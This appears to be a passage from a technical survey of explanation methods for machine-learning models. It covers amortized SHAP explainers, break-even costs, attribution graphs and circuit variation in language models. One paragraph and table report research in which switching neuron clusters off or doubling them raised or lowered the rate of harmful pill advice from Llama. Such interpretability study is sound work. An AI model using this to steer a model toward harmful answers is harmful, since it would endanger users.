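For one input, let $\tilde\phi$ be the noisy estimate and $\hat\phi$ the network's prediction. The expected training loss splits into two parts:

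$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi - \tilde\phi \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat\phi - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi] \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\phi - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi] \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the noise in the estimates, which the network cannot change. Training therefore moves the prediction towards $\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi]$, the average that the estimator would give over many runs. This average is the true SHAP value only if the estimator is unbiased. Otherwise the network learns the biased value, and more training data will not remove the bias.

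Training a network on the outputs of a more accurate estimator can therefore produce worse explanations. Suppose one estimator always returns a value 0.1 too high, and another is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.3. Their mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, so the first is better for explaining a single point. But a network trained on the first will also be 0.1 too high everywhere, while one trained on the second can approach the true values.

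Noise still makes learning slower. For a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent (small corrections after each example), Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the expected excess loss of the form

$$\frac{C\,(N + c)}{T + 1},$$

where $N$ measures the noise, $T$ is the number of training steps, and $C$ and $c$ depend on the data and the size of the solution. Noisier estimates need more steps to reach the same bound. They expect the same general pattern for neural networks, although very noisy estimates could prevent training from working at all.

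Permutation sampling, which averages a feature's contribution over random feature orders, is unbiased, so its estimates qualify as training targets. Kernel SHAP has a small bias that shrinks as the number of coalitions grows, but it also worked well. SGD-Shapley, which solves Kernel SHAP's regression by gradient descent, has a larger bias. Its estimates often had the lowest squared error of the three, but the network trained on them did worse than the estimates themselves.

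Noise inflates absolute values, so an analyst who wants a mean absolute score should train the network on signed attributions and take absolute values afterwards.

### Results on photographs

Covert and colleagues ran their main test on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with each photograph divided into 196 patches. They trained on 9,469 images and checked the results on 100 images against Kernel SHAP with a million coalitions per image.

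Trained on estimates from only 512 coalitions per image, the explainer had about the same squared error as Kernel SHAP with 20,000 coalitions, a speed-up of about 40 times if training is excluded. Averaging 39 independent 512-coalition estimates for each image would give about the same error. The network had only one such estimate per image, so its improvement over that estimate must have come from learning from other images.

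They also compared the two approaches with the same computing budget. Kernel SHAP used 2,440 coalitions per image, while the explainer was trained on estimates from 2,257 coalitions per image and used the rest of the budget for up to 50 rounds of training. The explainer had a lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and at most sizes it also did better on new images. FastSHAP was about as accurate as the explainer for the same amount of computing, and slightly more accurate at the largest budget.

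LIME was harder to amortize. Some images have much larger LIME attributions than others, and a network can achieve a low squared error by fitting those and predicting almost zero for the rest. The network did this, so the squared error fell but the order of the patches became less accurate than in the original estimates. Rescaling every estimate to the same length modestly improved the order when the estimates were noisy. SHAP values mostly avoid this problem because they must add up to the change in the model's output, which keeps their scale more consistent.

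### The break-even point

Training an explainer is worthwhile only if it replaces enough separate explanations. If training costs $T$, a separate explanation costs $c$, and one pass of the explainer costs $e$, the break-even number of points is

$$n^* = \frac{T}{c - e}.$$

For the Imagenette experiment, the computation for all three can be measured in queries to the image classifier. Each training image needs 512 queries for its estimate. One round of training takes as much computation as 3.65 queries per image, so 50 rounds take the equivalent of 182.5. Estimates and training together take 6.6 million queries for the 9,469 training images, and estimates for the 1,962 validation images add another million. A Kernel SHAP explanation of similar accuracy takes 20,000 queries, while one pass of the explainer takes the equivalent of about 1.2.

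The table compares this with the timings that Jethani and colleagues report for FastSHAP.

| Explainer and dataset | Training cost | Cost of one Kernel SHAP explanation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic amortization, Imagenette | 7.6 million queries | 20,000 queries | 380 images |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes | 65 seconds | 135 images |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 694 minutes | 27 seconds | 1,530 images |

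The FastSHAP rows give a rougher comparison because the running times are not matched for accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 took longer partly because the dataset has 50,000 training images.

Explaining all 9,469 Imagenette training images this way takes about 25 times less computation, including training and validation. Trying several learning rates would add to the computation needed for training. Covert and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how good the estimates must be to reach a given accuracy, so a user may have to generate more after a first attempt.

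The count towards the break-even point restarts whenever the model changes. A bank that retrains its loan model every month must also train a new explainer, or at least retrain the old one, every month. Better methods for explaining single points also raise the break-even point. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, for example, describes a 2026 method that fits only the odd component of the value function, the part that changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement. An unbiased estimator of this kind could also supply better training data for an explainer, which would offset some of the rise.

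If the bank only wants a global average, it can explain a sample of applications and does not need an explainer. An explainer is more useful if the bank wants all million rows of the explanation matrix, for example to cluster them or look for unusual decisions.

Averaging a million predicted explanations can also give an inaccurate score, because an explainer can have the same error at many points, whereas errors from random sampling partly cancel between points. In the product model, the attributions are ½ when the signs match and −½ when they differ. A linear explainer cannot represent this pattern, so its best prediction is 0 everywhere, and the mean absolute score falls from ½ to 0.

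*GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series such as heartbeats, had a similar problem. Its explainer treated every position in the series alike, so it could not learn that attributions depend on position. Without an extra input marking the position, it learned only to predict the average target.

### Newer explainers

Recent explainers extend amortization to other kinds of model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) covers neural operators, networks that map one function to another, such as the starting state of a physical system to a later one. It trains one explainer on grids of several resolutions so that the explainer does not depend on a particular grid. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) explains text classifiers with a version of the language model BERT and trains it on estimates from 25 random feature orders, chosen for their stability. Covert and colleagues leave open whether it is better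 to train on a few accurate estimates or many rough ones.

Amortization can also serve as an experimental control. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of explainer for several definitions of a missing feature, so differences between the explanations are less likely to come from differences in estimation software.

ShapPFN is a pretrained model for tabular data that explains its own predictions: it computes an attribution for each feature and adds them up to get the prediction. During training, an additional loss pushes the attributions towards SHAP values. In tests on 14 datasets, *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* reports an average $R^2$ of 0.96 between these attributions and Kernel SHAP's, compared with 0.18 without the additional loss. Explaining 50 points took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 150 background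 rows.

ShapPFN predicted about as well as a similar model trained without attributions, though less well than the leading model in the comparison. The explanation tests covered only datasets with at most 11 columns. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its loan model with ShapPFN to use it.

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) predicts attributions for a new dataset from a table of inputs and the model's outputs, without access to the model itself. It was pretrained on artificial datasets with known SHAP values. In the paper's tests, it was competitive with explainers that had learned from 2 to 10 SHAP explanations of the actual model.

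Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest using ExplainerPFN when a company will not let outsiders query its model. But models with identical outputs can have different SHAP values, as in the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy. ExplainerPFN has to give the same attributions for all of them, so it cannot show which of the two columns a model uses. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this limit and describe their attributions as "true to the data" rather than to the model. An auditor who needs to know whether a model uses gender directly, or only a column closely related to it, still needs access to the model.

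### Stopping early when only the top words matter

An explainer network tries to predict every attribution. Mor and colleagues wanted only the 20 words with the highest global scores under the one-word version of Anchor, so they could avoid much of the work on other words. Their algorithm is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it has a usable answer whenever the user decides to stop:

1. Sort the documents by the classifier's confidence, highest first. Other orders gave similar results.
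2. For each word in the next document, calculate the highest score it could still reach if every remaining occurrence were an anchor. Skip the word if this is below the lowest score in the current top 20.
3. Otherwise, run the Anchor test on the word and update its score using the documents processed so far.
4. Update the top 20 and continue with the next document.

Suppose the score is the square root of the number of anchors, and the 20th word on the current list has 40 anchors. Another word has 3 anchors so far and 12 occurrences left. It can reach at most 15 anchors, fewer than 40, so the algorithm can skip testing those 12 occurrences. This optimistic bound reduced the running time by 30–40%.

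Skipping words is safe with the square-root score because anchor counts never fall. It is riskier with the average or probabilistic score, which can fall as more documents arrive. The 20th-best score may then drop below the bound of a word the algorithm has already skipped.

Mor and colleagues also sped up each Anchor test in three ways. They limited Anchor's language model to 50 possible replacement words for each gap instead of 500. They lowered the confidence required to accept a word, which reduces the number of altered documents. They also lowered the precision threshold, from 0.95 to as little as 0.55, for words already found to be anchors elsewhere. The changes had different effects on the quality of the word list, measured by how far deleting the words lowered the classifier's probability.

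| Change | Effect on the quality of the word list |
|---|---|
| 50 replacement words instead of 500 | Consistently better |
| Lower confidence requirement | Better in most cases, slightly worse for positive tweets about *The Social Dilemma* |
| Lower precision threshold for words with earlier anchors | Largest loss from a single change |
| All changes together | Usually a mild loss, but better for negative coronavirus tweets |

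The smaller set of replacements may have helped because the language model's less likely suggestions fit the sentence badly. Lower confidence makes each test less reliable, but many of the errors can cancel out when a word appears in many documents. Lowering the precision threshold is different because it favours words that are already doing well. A word that becomes an anchor by mistake in early documents faces an easier test in later ones, which can make the same mistake more likely to recur.

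Ignoring common function words and words with fewer than five occurrences saved more time. These measures made the computation up to 30 times faster. In one example, the list available after a few seconds was better than the final lists that the square-root and average scores produced after ten minutes.

The faster versions generally found about 80% of the top 20 words from the full calculation, or 16 of them. The overlap was lower in some tests with BERT and logistic regression. Different words can be equally influential, so a changed list is not necessarily worse. But a user who wants to know whether a particular word belongs in the top 20 should run the full calculation for that word and for words with similar scores.

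The same idea applies to SHAP values. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives a stopping rule for finding the $k$ features with the highest values, without ordering them. The rule accepts a feature just outside the true top $k$ if its value is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the $k$th, and limits the probability of a worse mistake to $\delta$. The tolerance keeps the calculation from running almost indefinitely when two features near the cut-off are nearly tied.

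### Rare inputs and individual decisions

An explainer network and the faster Anchor algorithm both explain each input only roughly and use evidence from other inputs to compensate, so they are least reliable for inputs that resemble few others. Mor and colleagues' filter removes a word that occurs four times, even if it decides the outcome every time. If a pattern affects one loan application in a thousand, a training set of 10,000 contains about ten examples, and getting them wrong barely raises the explainer network's average loss.

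New data can cause the same problem on a larger scale. The proof that FastSHAP's best possible explainer returns exact SHAP values covers only inputs from the distribution used in training. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a similarly limited guarantee for systems that learn by acting, covering only the situations the system encounters. Covert and colleagues tested new photographs from the same collection, so their results do not show how an explainer would perform if, for example, a recession changed who applies for loans.

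Even on familiar data, an explainer network with a low average error can produce bad explanations for individual inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier labelled a restaurant review as negative. An accurate explanation attributed the label to the words "not amazing", but the explainer network attributed it to "Better than" instead.

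There are two ways to look for inputs where the explainer's error is likely to be large. One trains 20 explainers with different random seeds and measures how much their attributions disagree. The other trains a network to predict the explainer's error from the input. In tests on Yelp reviews, the average squared error was 0.11 overall but 0.07 for the half that seemed most reliable. On a dataset of toxic and harmless text, the corresponding errors were 0.032 and 0.007. Neither method is reliable for inputs unlike the training data, since 20 explainers trained on the same examples can agree on the same wrong answer.

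For the doubtful cases, Monteiro Paes and colleagues run a sampling method on the original model and take a weighted average of the two explanations:

$$\lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{network}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampling}}.$$

They choose $\lambda$ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty, using data set aside for this. The mixture can be more accurate than either explanation because the errors of the two are partly independent. After they mixed explanations for 20% of the Yelp reviews, the worst 4% of explanations ranked the words more accurately than the worst 10% had before.

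A rejected applicant needs an explanation of only one decision, and the bank can run Kernel SHAP on it in full in a fifth of a second, so it does not need to approximate. The bank can use approximate explanations to search a million applications for patterns, then recompute in full any explanation that it intends to show to a customer or use as evidence about a particular case.

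## From single prompts to general claims about a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text, called the prompt. SHAP and LIME can estimate how much each word of the prompt affects the prediction, but they don't show the steps the model takes to reach it. Researchers who trace those steps can explain one output in detail, but they then have to work out what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

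### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the internal features that led a model to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one like this:

1. Train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the parts of the model that process each token separately. It has millions of features, and only a few are active at once. A feature here is an internal unit that responds to something in the text, such as mentions of Texas, rather than a column in a table.
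2. Run the prompt and record the active features. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
3. Fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Feature $s$ contributes $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
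4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 1.5, the edge between them is 3.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

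The graph is a local explanation because its error nodes, attention pattern and active features are all specific to one prompt. Without the error nodes, the transcoder version of a small research model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

A graph also leaves out how the attention pattern arose. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

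### What a graph costs

The transcoder only has to be trained once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Each graph then takes roughly one backward pass through the model per active feature. In their largest transcoder for Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, so a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 passes. They sometimes save time by tracing only the most influential features, but the computation required still limited their evaluation to 260 graphs.

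Reading a graph takes even longer, since a pruned one often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic, the company that developed the method, says it takes a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand graphs would take a year and a half of full-time work. Many of those hours would yield little, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

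### Weights that hold for every prompt

Part of each connection between features is the same for every prompt. Each feature writes one fixed pattern into the model's running state and reads another from it. The match between what feature $i$ writes and what feature $j$ reads gives this fixed part, called the virtual weight $V_{ij}$. In principle, a table of these weights would be a global explanation built without local ones.

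In practice, many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To filter it out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

Suppose two features feed the same target. One has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active at the same time as the target, so its adjusted weight is 0. The other has a virtual weight of 1 and an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, so its adjusted weight is 2. The expectations are averages over many tokens, so the adjusted weights again depend on aggregating over data. A simpler version of the formula is close to averaging the edges of many attribution graphs.

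The adjustment has two weaknesses. If a feature with a weight of −5 always suppresses the target, the two are never active together, so the feature's adjusted weight is 0 despite its large effect. Some connections with tiny virtual weights also rank near the top because their two features are so often active together. Separately, the virtual weights omit influence that passes through attention.

Global weights worked best on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues examined the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that detect a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 feed into features for answers ending in 5. Because the researchers could check every feature on every sum, they also found labels they had got wrong when relying on example texts. Outside such tasks,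 they found global connections mostly hard to understand.

### Adding up positions and phrasings

The alternative is to combine graphs. The same feature can appear at many positions in one graph, so the first step is usually to merge its copies. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for image generators, where the positions are patches of the image. Merging reduces its graphs from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. Building one graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100, and each graph explains a single internal feature at one position and one step of the generation process.

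They merge the copies of a feature by adding their attributions, which preserves the total but can hide cancellations, as signed averages do. They then prune the graph to the most influential nodes, which may remove a feature with large but opposite effects at two patches. Pruning before merging, or storing the sum of absolute attributions alongside the signed sum, would avoid this.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, combine results over different phrasings of the same fact. Their method edits one fact in a model, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and scores each feature by how much its role in the attribution graph changes. To pool the scores over $m$ phrasings, they add up a feature's scores over token positions, divide by the median score for that phrasing, and discard features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. They then take a power mean of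 the scores $\Phi_i(p)$:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

| Scores on four phrasings | $\rho = \tfrac12$ | $\rho = 1$ (ordinary mean) | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

With an exponent of ½, the square roots in the second row are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, and squaring it gives 1. With an exponent of 2, the squares average 64, and the square root of that average is 8. The lower exponent therefore favors features that recur across phrasings, and the higher one favors features that stand out on any single phrasing. LIME's square-root score does not have this effect, because it takes the root after adding.

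Friedman and Song released the pooling tool without evaluating it, and their other results are a reason to be careful with recurrence. One feature was among the top results for 12 of 25 edits to mostly unrelated facts. It had no clear meaning and was active where the editing method writes its changes, so it probably reflects the editing rather than any fact. A setting that favors recurring features would rank such a feature highly. Running the same analysis on unrelated facts is a way to find and remove it with little computation.

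### Clustering features by what they do

Pooling one feature at a time can also miss a mechanism that recurs across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none because the transcoder had split the concept over several features, each active in some contexts. Researchers usually deal with this by grouping related features by hand.

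Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping. They work with the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, and describe each neuron on each prompt by two lists of numbers. One contains the contribution of every input token to the neuron's activation, and the other the neuron's contribution to each likely next token. ADAG then works as follows:

1. For every two neurons, compute the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, and set negative values to zero.
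2. Take the harmonic mean of the two similarities, and average it over the prompts in which both neurons appear.
3. Group the neurons with spectral clustering, the technique SpRAy uses to group heatmaps.
4. Have a language model write candidate descriptions of each group. A second model tries to predict the group's attributions from each description, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

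The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If two neurons respond to the same words (0.9) but have almost unrelated effects on the output (0.1), the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. However, two neurons that appear together on a single prompt can get the same similarity as two that behave alike on every prompt, so a cluster is not necessarily a recurring mechanism.

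Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions about state capitals. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% for k-means. But the clusters overlapped a lot, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 out of a possible 1. For eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of outputs scored better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison gave ADAG an advantage, because it could choose the best of 20 attempts.

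Switching clusters off gives stronger evidence. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the answer to the Dallas question. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced this to 52.7%, and switching off a cluster for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer.

They also studied more than 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. For each cluster, they measured how its attribution correlated with the rate of harmful answers across the variants. They then switched the cluster off or doubled it on the original prompt, where 28% of answers were harmful without either change.

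| Cluster | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers when off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill safety | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| The word "ridiculous" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflecting medication questions | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The correlation and the intervention agree for the first two clusters, but switching off any of the other three had the opposite effect to the one the correlation suggests. A pattern across many prompts is therefore not enough to show what a group of neurons does. The interventions are also limited, because they used a single prompt and switching off the pill safety cluster made 21% of the answers incoherent.

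### How much circuits differ between prompts

Combining graphs makes sense only if the prompts share a mechanism. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether they do by looking for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are enough to perform a task.

Lightly rewording a prompt often changes little in the explanation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate text, reports that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did, although renaming the labels in the prompt reduced the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two styles of prompt shared an average of 73% of the attention heads that represent a task. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares circuits of 500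 connections for rephrasings of one question, and 66 connections appeared in all of them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) likewise describes a core of features that recur across 100 prompts per concept, while less central features vary.

Changing the form of the sentence has a larger effect on the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits for sentences with the same template overlapped substantially, but circuits for two different templates had almost no overlap. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in another model, Pythia, they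 depended on finer details of wording.

However, two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using either common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the team had trained to use two separate rules.

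Some of the variation comes from the search itself. Makou and colleagues got different circuits even when they repeated the search with the same kind of tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 searches for one task, run with varying settings. Together, the searches selected 464 different connections, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

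High overlap can also mislead, because sharing components is weak evidence that two prompts use the same mechanism. With one search method, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) found that the circuits for any two tasks in Gemma-2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 at the level of whole components. The circuits for a logic task and for identifying the recipient in a sentence were identical.

A better test is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. Makou and colleagues' circuits passed this test when only the frequency of the tokens changed. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the variants of a task differed in ways such as syntax, and fewer than half of the pairs passed. The mechanism therefore seems to depend more on a sentence's form than on its specific words, though Makou and colleagues tested only simple tasks and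 models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

If a model uses different mechanisms for two templates, averaging their graphs may produce a circuit that matches neither, much as averaging hid the two groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' data. It is safer to group prompts by circuit first and combine graphs only within each group.

### From chosen prompts to general claims

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in at least one context. They also warn that their tools biased which cases they could present. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word before Haiku started writing the line. This supports the claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes, but it doesn't show how often, because in the other poems the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

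To estimate how often a mechanism operates, researchers need to draw prompts at random from a defined population. If the mechanism appears on all ten prompts in a random sample, it could still be absent from up to 26% of the population, at 95% confidence. If it appears on all 100 prompts in a larger sample, that limit falls to 3%. Researchers can't calculate such a limit from prompts they chose because the graphs were easy to read.

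Reading 100 graphs would take weeks, but testing a hypothesis takes much less work than forming one, because a test needs only ordinary runs of the model and no new graphs. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested something testable, whether or not the later test succeeded. For ten of their experiments, they altered the relevant features across a grid of prompts, and annotators labelled the images without knowing which ones had been altered.

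Researchers can do the same with a language model by reading a few graphs, predicting what will happen when they suppress a group of features, and checking the prediction on hundreds of random prompts. The prompts where the prediction fails are the best candidates for the next graphs, since the model may be using a different mechanism on them.
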